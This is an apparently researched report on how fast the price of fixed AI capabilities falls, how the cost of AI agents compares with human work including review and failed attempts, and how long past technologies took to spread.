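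Across all the milestones, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The highest rate comes from only four models over seven months, during which the price of matching GPT-4o on the science questions fell 63-fold. Annualizing such short periods can produce absurd rates. Kaliaperumal reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget model from OpenAI, beat the company's eleven-week-old flagship on seven of ten tests of professional and agent work at a fifth of the price per token. At that rate, the price would fall 2,000-fold in a year. Epoch AI itself doubted that the fastest declines would last.

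Gundlach and colleagues priced whole benchmark runs instead of tokens. They combined token counts from Epoch AI with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and fitted

ln(cost of the run) = a + b × ln(score / (1 − score)) + c × t

where t is time in years. The second term accounts for the score, so e^(−c) is the factor by which the cost of a given score falls each year. Their main estimates include only best-value models, which means they dropped any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost.

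| Benchmark | Annual factor of decline, best-value models | 90% confidence interval | Annual factor, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6 |

They summarise this as the price falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The software estimate comes from only 13 observations, and its interval includes the possibility that the price rose.

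The most recent estimate, from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), uses purchases on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch easily between models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu estimated how the price per token varies with a model's capability, speed and other features, much as Aizcorbe and colleagues did for phones, and tracked the price of a fixed combination of these features from February 2024 to October 2026. That price fell 71% a year, or by a factor of 3.4, while the average price buyers paid fell only 17% a year.

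The two results are consistent if buyers kept choosing better models. Each year buyers moved, on average, to a model that would have cost about 2.9 times as much at constant prices, which offset most of the saving from falling prices. Mobile phone buyers did much the same in the 2010s.

| Measure | Unit priced | Period | Models | Annual factor of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Token | 2021 to February 2025 | Cheapest at each milestone | 9 to 900 |
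| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark run | April 2024 to November 2025 | Best value | 5 to 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues, constant quality | Token | February 2024 to October 2026 | All paid models, weighted by use | 3.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, average price paid | Token | February 2024 to October 2026 | All paid models, weighted by use | 1.2 |

### Why the estimates differ

Comparing prices per token overstates the saving when newer models use more tokens. In July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.28 per million output tokens, about two-thirds less than the $0.88 median for comparable models. But it used 210 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's set of benchmarks, compared with a median of 62 million. At these prices, the output would cost about $59 for DeepSeek's model and $55 for a typical one.

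The period studied also matters, because Gundlach and colleagues started in April 2024, after much of the early drop in the price of GPT-4-level performance. They suggest that prices may fall unusually fast when a technology is very new, which fits Korzekwa's observation that many easy improvements remain after a first version appears.

Estimates can differ by a factor of two or more depending on which models a researcher includes. The best-value models are the right group for finding the earliest date at which a capability becomes affordable, because a careful buyer would choose one of them. The marketplace data also include the many buyers who choose for speed or reliability, or who don't switch models. Even so, that marketplace is more competitive than most, because large firms with negotiated contracts don't use it.

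How fast prices fall depends most on the level of performance. When Gundlach and colleagues divided models by their science scores, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. New capabilities start out very expensive, with a lot of waste to remove, such as the early o3's 1,024 attempts. At the low end, small models already performed well enough for about ten cents per million tokens, which left little to cut.

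A single capability can go through both stages. In 2023 and 2024, the price per token of matching GPT-4's science score fell nearly 300-fold in 14 months, then stopped falling for the rest of the data. A constant annual percentage therefore describes one capability's price poorly, even if it describes the average of many quite well. For a newly demonstrated capability, a forecast based on the average rate will probably put the first large price cuts too late and the last ones too early.

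### Algorithms, hardware and competition

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate the causes of the decline. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so any company with suitable hardware can run the model and sell access. Competition between those companies should keep the price close to the cost of running the model. If it does, the fall in open-weight prices reflects technical progress, and any faster fall in the whole market reflects shrinking profit margins. Dividing the rate at which open-weight prices fell by the rate at which hardware costs fell gives the contribution of better algorithms.

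| Source of the decline | Annual factor, science | Annual factor, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Stronger competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| All three multiplied | 5.3 | 11.7 |

"Algorithms" here covers everything technical, including better training data, except the hardware. One important method is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Another is the mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token. For example, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), DeepSeek's V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which cuts the computation per token 18-fold.

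The hardware figure is slightly too high because Gundlach and colleagues treated a gain in performance per dollar as an equal fall in cost. According to the title of the Epoch AI study they used, performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which lowers the cost of a computation by 23%. Correcting this raises the contribution of algorithms to about 3.5.

A bigger weakness is that the estimate uses only the best-value models. Across all the open-weight models with science scores, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and the confidence interval includes no fall at all. This doesn't disprove rapid progress in algorithms, because many developers were aiming for goals other than a cheap science score. But the factor of three describes the most efficient models, not the typical one.

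Improvements in hardware alone would make AI affordable far more slowly, since a factor of 1.4 a year halves the cost only every two years. Most of the speed therefore depends on researchers continuing to find better methods. Such progress can stall or jump, as it did in genome sequencing, where the cost fell sharply when laboratories changed machines in 2008.

### Why the best models keep getting more expensive

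The price of the best score rose even as the price of any given score fell. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cost of running each of three benchmarks on the model that held the record at the time, and found that it grew by 3 to 18 times a year. The range is rough because each benchmark had only five to seven record-holders, but the cost rose on all three.

Both trends can hold at once because they follow different models. Suppose the price of any fixed score falls by a factor of 5 each year, and that matching this year's record costs 15 times as much, at today's prices, as matching last year's. Running the record-holder then costs 15 / 5 = 3 times as much as it did a year ago. Last year's record score, meanwhile, costs a fifth of what it did. In general,

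growth in frontier cost = (cost of new record / cost of old record, both at today's prices) / annual factor of decline

The best available performance gets cheaper only if a new record needs little extra computing, but developers have often raised scores by using larger models and longer reasoning. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run fixed, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast as they did without that limit. Spending mattered much less in mathematics, where a $0.10 run reached about the same score as a $1.00 run had three months earlier.

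Harder tests also cost more to run. In ARC-AGI-3, the player must work out the rules and aim of an unfamiliar game by trial and error. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it in September 2026, in a run that cost about $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Nine months earlier, GPT-5.2 Pro's 100 puzzles would have cost less than $1,200. The cost also depends partly on the software around the model. With a simpler setup that kept only the notes Astra chose to carry forward, its best score was 62.7%, in a run that cost $26,000.

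List prices show a similar split. Du found that token prices halved in just over a year among cheap models but hardly fell among flagships. That evidence is weak, because Du defined the groups by price, so a flagship that became much cheaper would have moved into another group. But buyers did have a wide range of prices to choose from by August 2026. The average task on Artificial Analysis's benchmarks cost 3 cents with DeepSeek V4 Flash, $1.86 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *机构Artificial Analysis：DeepSeek V4-Flash运行成本全球最低*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

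Forecasters who want to know when an existing capability will become affordable should therefore track its fixed-capability price. Frontier cost measures what a buyer who always wants the best model will have to spend. Many buyers behave this way. On OpenRouter, the typical leading model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, mostly to newer models from other companies, even though its price and quality had not changed.

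### Do low prices reflect low costs?

A company can sell below cost to win customers, as solar panel makers did after 2023 and Waymo probably still does. If AI developers do the same, prices could partly rise again.

There is some evidence of this. Zhang and colleagues found that two heavily used models launched at promotional prices that their developers later raised. Google raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Flash in August 2026. The DeepSeek increase came soon after the ARC results above, so the $2.80 limit may have been too low to last. But even at ten times that limit, the price would have fallen more than 160-fold from that of the early o3.

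Other evidence suggests that most prices cover the cost of inference. DeepSeek reportedly had a gross margin above 50% in mid-2026, so running its models cost less than half of what customers paid. The figure comes from unnamed sources while the company was preparing to sell shares, and it covers the whole business, not one cheap model. The prices of best-value open-weight models also fell by a factor of 4.6 or 4.7 a year. Companies that only host such models have no training costs to recover and little reason to sell at a loss for years.

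Some high prices were also well above cost. In early 2025 DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du argues that reasoning can't be inherently expensive if a company could profitably sell it at that price. This depends on DeepSeek having made a profit on R1, but the 27-fold difference in price is so large that OpenAI could have had a wide margin on o1 even if DeepSeek didn't.

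Gross margins leave out the cost of training, which developers have to recover quickly. A leading model on OpenRouter lost 96% of its revenue share in its first year. But the market was growing so fast that revenue from a typical leading model still on sale after a year was only about 8% lower. If that growth slows, developers may have to charge more for new models or train fewer of them, and either would slow the fall in prices.

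Even a large subsidy changes a forecast of the lag very little, far less than a halt in technical progress would. If today's price covers half the true cost, the unsubsidised price is twice as high. When costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the unsubsidised price drops to today's level in four or five months.

### The gap between open-weight and closed models

The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is a second measure of how fast a capability spreads. The developer of a closed model decides where it runs and sets its price. Once an open-weight model matches it, any number of companies can sell the same capability. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones by a few months to a year. In November 2025 they found that open-weight models offered the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models had most of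 the highest scores.

By late 2026 the gap depended heavily on the task:

| Test | Open-weight model | Leading closed model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, July 2026 | Kimi K3: 93.4% | Claude Opus 5: 97.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1, October and November 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 94.5% | GPT-6.2: 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2, October and November 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 78.1% | GPT-6.2: 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, October and November 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 5.8% | GPT-6.2: 100% |

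The first two tests are nearly too easy to separate good models, so they make the gap look small. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June, which puts DeepSeek's model more than four months behind. On ARC-AGI-3, DeepSeek's model scored lower in October than the 7.8% GPT-5.6 had reached in July, and GPT-6 had come close to a perfect score at the start of September. The newest capability was still available only from closed models, while anyone who hosted the weights could offer older ones.

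A model with open weights can still be too large to run at home. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Even at one byte each, they would take up 552 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people will use the model through a hosting company or DeepSeek itself, which at launch charged $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and double at busy times.

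Publishing a model's weights makes its capability harder to take away. Developers typically stop offering a model on OpenRouter after about 16 months, and a business that relies on a closed model then has to test and adopt a replacement. With an open-weight model, the business can keep using the same weights for as long as it can find, or afford to run, a computer with enough memory to hold them.

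## AI agents compared with the cost of human work

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, to work through a task in many steps. A task can take millions of tokens. The cost ratio is the cost of having an AI system do a task divided by the cost of having a human do it. Published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 imply a ratio between about 1% and 100%.

### What a time horizon measures

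METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors attempt most of its software tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then try each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which amounts to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

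where t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

METR first put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released a few months later, reached 4 hours 50 minutes, according to *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), an interview with a METR researcher. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results in November 2026 and warned that such capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

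An agent can reach a long time horizon at a cost that no customer would pay. METR wants to find the limit of what agents can do, so it gives them enough tokens for their success rate to stop rising. Half the attempts at tasks of that length also fail, and someone has to check the work to find the failures.

METR's tasks also suit agents better than most jobs do, because they are self-contained and a computer can score them. The contractors start with no knowledge of the project, so an employee who knows the code could be much faster. If that employee needed a third of the time, the agent's cost relative to the human's would triple.

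### Ord's hourly rates

In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked whether agents' costs were growing faster than their horizons. He defined

hourly cost = cost of a task at the agent's time horizon / length of the horizon in human hours

If horizons and task costs both triple each year, the hourly cost of record-breaking agents stays the same. If task costs instead grow fivefold each year, that hourly cost rises by two-thirds a year.

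Ord used a METR chart that shows the horizon each agent reaches as its budget per task grows. He couldn't use METR's total spending, because some runs continued long after the agent had stopped improving. Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so a constant hourly cost appears as a straight line with a slope of 1. The line with the lowest hourly cost that still touches an agent's curve gives the agent's best hourly rate, and Ord calls the point where they touch the sweet spot. Beyond that point, each extra dollar adds less to the horizon. He places the saturation point where a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only about 1%.

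| Worker | Hourly cost on a cheaper part of the curve | Hourly cost near the longest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |

At $350 an hour, o3 would cost $525 to attempt a 90-minute task and would fail half the time. The engineer would cost $180.

Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord takes this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, METR's trend shows when capabilities are first demonstrated, and the delay before they become affordable to use will grow.

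He acknowledges that the chart covers few models and that he did not plot hourly cost against release date. He adds that METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of o1, an expensive earlier model, so those models' true costs could be several times lower.

### Costs measured run by run

A published reply to Ord uses METR's records of individual runs and reaches the opposite conclusion. It multiplies the number of tokens in each run by the model's average price per token on OpenRouter, then divides the result by the human cost of the same task. The main estimate covers successful runs on tasks close to each agent's 50% horizon. For recent leading agents, the cost ratio was roughly 3%, equivalent to $3.60 an hour compared with $120 an hour for Ord's human engineer. The ratio showed no upward trend from one model to the next.

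The author also calculated an affordable horizon, the longest task for which an agent has at least a 50% chance of both succeeding and staying under a spending cap. The horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both without a cap and with caps of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32 of the human cost. The 1/32 cap allows the agent $3.75 for each hour the task would take a human.

The two methods give very different costs for GPT-5. Ord puts the cost at $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. In METR's run records, GPT-5's median successful run on tasks of one to two hours cost $1.29, roughly a hundredth as much per hour.

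| | Ord | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cost counted | The budget allowed for every task | What the agent actually spent |
| Divided by | The agent's fitted horizon | The human cost of the same task |
| Failed attempts | Covered by the budget | Left out of the main estimate |
| GPT-5 and o3 prices | Estimated from o1 | Each model's own price |
| Models | Those on one 2025 chart | More models, including newer ones |

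The estimated hourly cost depends heavily on how cost is defined. METR fits one curve to tasks of all lengths, so a success on a four-hour task raises the fitted horizon even when that horizon is under two hours. The budget has to be large enough for the four-hour task, though most tasks never use it all. Ord's method then divides the cost of a four-hour task by a horizon of perhaps 1.6 hours. In the reply, a version of that method applied to the run records gave $5 to $59 an hour, which was 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful runs.

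Revised data explain much less. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated its time horizons with a larger set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's by 55%. If the cost per task stayed the same, GPT-5's hourly cost would fall by about a third.

The 3% figure counts only successes, which favours tasks that happen to be cheap for agents. Including failures raised the ratio for OpenAI's early reasoning models, whose failed attempts were expensive, though their cost stayed below that of human work. If a failure costs five times as much as a success and half of all attempts succeed, a ratio of 3% becomes 18%, because there is one failure for every success.

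The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in the human times could move a 3% cost ratio to between 1.3% and 7%. Even with several of these corrections combined, agents would still cost less than people on tasks of this kind, excluding the cost of checking the work.

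Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) are also evidence against rising hourly costs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares human time with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. Token use rose in proportion to human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed 5 to 10 times as many tokens. Tokens per hour of human work therefore stayed level or fell. These figures cover only the cheapest successes, so the typical cost would be higher.

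Ord is right that getting a single agent to complete longer tasks becomes expensive. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task the best agents could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of human work to 14. They therefore needed nearly three times as many tokens per hour of human work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that newer models usually outperform older ones by more at large budgets.

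AISI also found that the horizon grew about 60% faster over the past year with the larger budget. A spending cap of a thirty-second of human cost barely slows the trend, but that cap works differently from AISI's. AISI allowed the same number of tokens for every task, even though longer tasks need bigger budgets. The cap based on human cost rises with the length of the task, because people cost more when they work for longer, so it allows $3.75 for a one-hour task and $150 for a 40-hour one.

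### How long a high cost would last

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that if a newly demonstrated ability costs too much at first, the problem is temporary, because later models need far fewer tokens for the same result. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. That December, GPT-5.2 on a low-effort setting needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or just over fivefold a year.

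Epoch AI roughly estimates that prices for AI in general fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, in line with the studies of fixed-capability prices. At those rates, o3's cost would fall from $350 an hour to an engineer's $120 in six to eight months.

Ord would not dispute that costs fall after a demonstration, since he expects buyers to wait for exactly that. His stronger claim is that the wait will keep getting longer. If the hourly cost of the newest agents rises by a factor r each year, and the cost of any given ability falls by a factor f each year, then

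increase in the lag per year = ln(r) / ln(f)

With r = 2 and f = 5, an ability demonstrated a year later takes about five months longer to become affordable. With r = 1, the lag stays the same. The run records suggest that r has been close to 1, at least for METR's software tasks.

The value of f is less certain for agents than for mathematics. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A model may also need to be a minimum size to work reliably as an agent, which would limit how far the cost can fall.

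### What agents cost in 2026

Until recently, a larger budget rarely improved agents' results on cybersecurity tasks, according to AISI, but by March 2026 it did. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of AISI's tests, reports that runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each and at most $60. Dividing the $60 maximum by the 14-hour horizon gives about $4 per hour of human work, or 4% of Ord's $120. This is close to the reply's 3%, even though it divides a maximum cost by a horizon, much as Ord did. The match is rough because the costs and the horizon may come from different models.

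Agents did much worse on open-ended research. METR (2026) tested them on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates suggested that people need about 16 hours for each 1% cut in training time, which METR priced at $2,500. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the budget at which people become better value than agents.

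| Model | Expenditure horizon | Total cut in training time | Share of the gain fit to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | $0 | None | |
| GPT-5.5 | $2,300 | About 1% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $3,300 | About 1.5% | 60% |

At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have cut the time by about 4%. The last column shows the judgement of the contest's maintainer, who rejected some changes because they were fitted too closely to the contest's target.

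Model tokens accounted for only about 10% to 30% of the spending in most runs, and the rest paid for computer time to run experiments. METR thinks its setup wasted experiments, but doubts that a more efficient one would have raised the final gains.

The cost of the human work is also a rough guess. If people could achieve a 1% cut for $1,000, the expenditure horizon of Opus 4.8 would drop to $120, and if they needed $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. METR published these results in July, and newer agents would probably do better.

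### Failed attempts and human checking

Buyers pay for failures as well as successes. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure agents, describes a measure called cost-of-pass, which divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so each success costs twice as much as an attempt. If a person has to check every attempt, the checking belongs in the formula too:

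cost per accepted result = (cost of one attempt + cost of its review) / success rate

A task that takes an engineer four hours costs $480 at $120 an hour. If an agent's attempt costs 3% of that, each attempt costs $14.40. If the agent succeeds half the time and an engineer spends 30 minutes reviewing each attempt, an accepted result costs ($14.40 + $60) / 0.5 = $149 on average. That is less than a third of the human cost, and $120 of the $149 pays for reviews.

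| Success rate | Review per attempt | Free agent | Agent at 3% of human cost | Agent at human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | $0 | $29 | $960 |
| 50% | 30 minutes | $120 | $149 | $1,080 |
| 50% | 2 hours | $480 | $509 | $1,440 |
| 80% | 30 minutes | $75 | $93 | $675 |
| 80% | 2 hours | $300 | $318 | $900 |

With 30-minute reviews, making the agent free would lower the cost from $149 to $120. Raising its success rate from 50% to 80% would lower it to $93. With two-hour reviews and a 50% success rate, even a free agent saves nothing. If reviewers earn the same as the people who would otherwise do the work, the agent is cheaper only when

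cost ratio per attempt + (review time / human time for the task) < success rate

In this example, the review has to take less than 47% of the four hours, or about 1 hour 53 minutes. Further cuts in token prices can raise that limit to two hours at most.

The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is too optimistic. Among tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the four-hour tasks divide the same way, and the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed ones, its first attempt has a 50% chance of success. After a failure, the task is more likely to be one that the agent can't do, so a second attempt has only a 17% chance. That attempt and its review cost $74 and save an expected $80 of human work, but a third attempt would cost more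 than it saves.

The buyer could instead make one attempt and give the failures to an engineer:

cost of a finished task = attempt + review + (1 − success rate) × human cost

The total is $14.40 + $60 + $240 = $314.40, about a third less than $480. According to METR, Patwardhan and colleagues include human rework in this way in GDPval, a test of AI models on real-world office work.

The success rate should also count only work that a careful person would accept. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. If half of an agent's attempts pass the tests but a reviewer accepts only 70% of those, the success rate is 35%, and an accepted result in the example costs $213 instead of $149. Mistakes that the reviewer misses would add further cost.

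People often work alongside agents instead of only checking their output, so human time remains a large cost. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people used an agent to speed up a program for training AI models. With Claude Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. At $150 an hour, this cut the cost of labour from $1,200 to about $660.

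For software tasks that a computer can check, the lag between demonstration and affordable use is already close to zero, because agents at their horizon cost a few percent of what a person would. Where a person has to check the work, the lag also depends on how quickly agents become reliable and how long review takes. According to Faisal, the best models still fall short of people on work that requires judgement, which is probably also the hardest to check quickly.

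## What large samples show about the lag, and what delays use after prices fall

AI agents could do some software tasks more cheaply than people almost as soon as they could do them, while solar power took 60 years to compete with coal. Researchers have collected larger samples of technologies to find a typical lag. They all measured how long a technology took to reach a certain level of sales or use, rather than how long its price took to fall to a buyer's threshold, so their figures combine the lag with part of the adoption delay.

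### From invention to common use

Gross and colleagues traced 13 technologies, including the car, the video recorder and four ways of generating electricity. They measured the time from the first laboratory test of a prototype to the year when the number in use reached 20% of its peak in an important early market, such as Denmark for wind power. The median was 32 years. LCD televisions were the quickest, at 20 years, and cars the slowest, at 69. The median time from prototype to first sale was 18 years, as was the median from first sale to the 20% mark.

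The figure for cars is high partly because of where the count stops. Americans had 258 million household vehicles in 2014. They first had a fifth of that number in 1954, when there was already about one vehicle for every three people. While a technology keeps growing, its peak rises, and the date at which it counts as common moves later. Gross and colleagues' figure of 24 years for LED bulbs is too low, because LEDs made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016 and had not yet met the definition.

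Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, studied an earlier stage, from the start of regular commercial production to the year when 2.5% of potential users had adopted the technology. For 16 energy technologies, from steam engines to electric bicycles, this stage lasted 22 years on average, or 18 without stationary steam engines, which took 85.

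Economists have also estimated how long after invention technologies arrive in each country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) puts the average at 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) gives 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries, and *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) gives 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries. Each later study built on the methods of the one before, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used independent methods.

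These economists infer a technology's arrival date from how its use grew afterwards. Only 57% of Fink and colleagues' estimates were plausible and precise enough to keep. The averages also give poor countries as much weight as rich ones. Advanced economies have typically adopted technologies 20 to 80 years before the global average, so 41 years is a poor guide to how long the first buyers waited.

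Several technologies appear in more than one study, which shows how much the definitions matter:

| Technology | Gross and colleagues | Bento and Wilson, main estimate | Bento and Wilson, widest estimate | Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 69 years | 23 years | 82 years | 39 years |
| Mobile phone | 29 years | 14 years | 55 years | 14 years |
| Wind power | 40 years | 15 years | 115 years | 23 years |
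| Nuclear power | 39 years | 13 years | 22 years | |
| Solar power | 55 years | | | 56 years |

The longest estimate of the lag for wind power starts in the 1890s, almost a century before Danish manufacturers began regular production. Forecasters can use an average such as "22 years" only if they know which two events mark its start and end.

Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failures, and Bento and Wilson chose technologies that had reached a mass market. Survivorship bias therefore probably makes both averages too short.

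Brian Potter's 2026 survey of inventions covers only the wait before an invention exists, so forecasters cannot use it to estimate how long buyers will wait afterwards. Marginal Revolution notes that some ideas that seem overdue needed a precursor first, so even the earlier wait can look longer than it was.

### When sales take off

New household products often sell slowly for years and then suddenly become popular. In *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997), Golder and Tellis found that sales rose by more than 400% on average at this point, which they call takeoff. For 16 types of product launched after the Second World War, takeoff came six years after launch on average, when only 1.7% of the potential market had bought one and the price had fallen to 63% of its starting level. Many products took off near $1,000, $500 or $100, which suggests that round numbers matter to households.

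A fall to 63% of the starting price over six years is only about 7% a year. The price of a fixed AI capability has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, so it drops that far in about three months. Sales of a new AI product won't necessarily take off that quickly, because its price can start far above what buyers will pay. Golder and Tellis also warn that cause and effect run both ways in their data, since lower prices raise sales and higher sales can lower prices.

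Most of the wait can come before launch. Bento and Wilson cite a study of 30 American products that took an average of 30 years to go from invention to market and another 14 to reach takeoff. AI developers often demonstrate a model and put it on sale within months, so they may avoid much of that first wait.

### Whether newer technologies spread faster

Golder and Tellis found that products launched before the Second World War took 18 years to take off, three times as long as later products did. Fink and colleagues found that technologies invented a century later reached countries in about a third of the time. The telegraph took 51 years on average, the internet six, and 4G mobile networks two. But Bento and Wilson found no clear acceleration in their sample.

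Part of the speed-up that Fink and colleagues found comes from their data. The records end in 2023, so 4G, which went on sale in Norway in 2009, could not have shown a lag of more than 14 years. Countries that get it later will raise the average. The starting points also differ. The count for 4G begins when customers could first buy it, while the count for electric cars begins with a prototype that General Motors built in 1973. The internet's lag is six years when counted from 1983, but it would be 20 years if counted from the ARPANET's first connection in 1969.

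Fink and colleagues date the mobile phone, the personal computer and the electric car all to 1973. The phone and the computer each took 14 years to reach the average country, while the electric car took 37. The type of technology therefore seems to matter at least as much as its starting date. Across the whole sample, differences between technologies account for 58% of the variation in arrival times, and differences between countries for 28%.

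### What carries over to software

These samples consist almost entirely of machines, materials and physical networks. More than half of Fink and colleagues' observations concern technologies from before 1900. Gross and colleagues found that ways of generating electricity took a median of 43 years to become common, compared with 27 for other products in their sample. They suggest this is partly because power stations last a long time and owners don't want to replace them early. A company can replace a computer program much sooner than a power station.

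Software can also use equipment that people already have. The UN intellectual property agency WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* contrasts language models, which run over the existing internet, with electric cars, which need charging stations. Applying a 32-year average to a new AI model would mean assuming that its adoption will be delayed until the equivalent of roads or power stations is built.

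The finding that products spread faster when they replace something familiar probably carries over. In Gross and colleagues' sample, such products became common in a median of 27 years, compared with 35.5 for products that created a new market. Bento and Wilson also found that ready substitutes spread faster, though they had to judge which technologies qualified. A technology's initial cost did not explain how long its early phase lasted.

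An AI system that suggests code inside a programmer's usual editor can readily replace typing, while one that runs a clinic without doctors would need new laws, insurance and ways of handling mistakes. Forecasters can expect these uses to spread at very different speeds, even if the same model does both jobs at the same price.

### The case that AI will spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for a long adoption delay in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. They separate three steps that move at different speeds: researchers invent a capability, companies turn it into a useful product, and then people and organisations adopt the product and adapt their work to it.

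In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, one company releases a better language model, another uses it to build a legal research tool, and law firms then have to be persuaded to use the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor classify most advances in generative AI as inventions. They see a few useful products and think widespread adoption is still far off.

Problems can arise at each step. In slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan describes a big gap between models and products, because testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful. According to the British magazine Prospect, he and Kapoor studied hospital systems that predict conditions such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and found that the systems often fail in real use. Their other example is driverless cars, which were delayed for years by unusual situations on the road,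 and cheaper computing would not have solved either problem.

Mistakes in hospitals and on roads can kill people, so these cases are weaker evidence about tasks such as drafting letters or writing programs that a computer can test. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, accepts that benchmarks can exaggerate usefulness and that safety-critical fields change slowly, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's effects. Much of the disagreement about speed therefore depends on how much of the economy is safety-critical.

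### Access, occasional use and reorganised work

Consumers got access to generative AI faster than to almost any earlier technology. WIPO (2026) reports that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, while the telegraph and the car took about four decades to spread around the world. It also says that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in one month, though the usual estimate is two months.

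These figures record when people first used the product, and many may have tried it only once. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the evidence of fast uptake by distinguishing instant access from meaningful integration, which takes longer. Similarly, early ARPANET sites had free access in 1971 but sent only about 1% of what their lines could carry.

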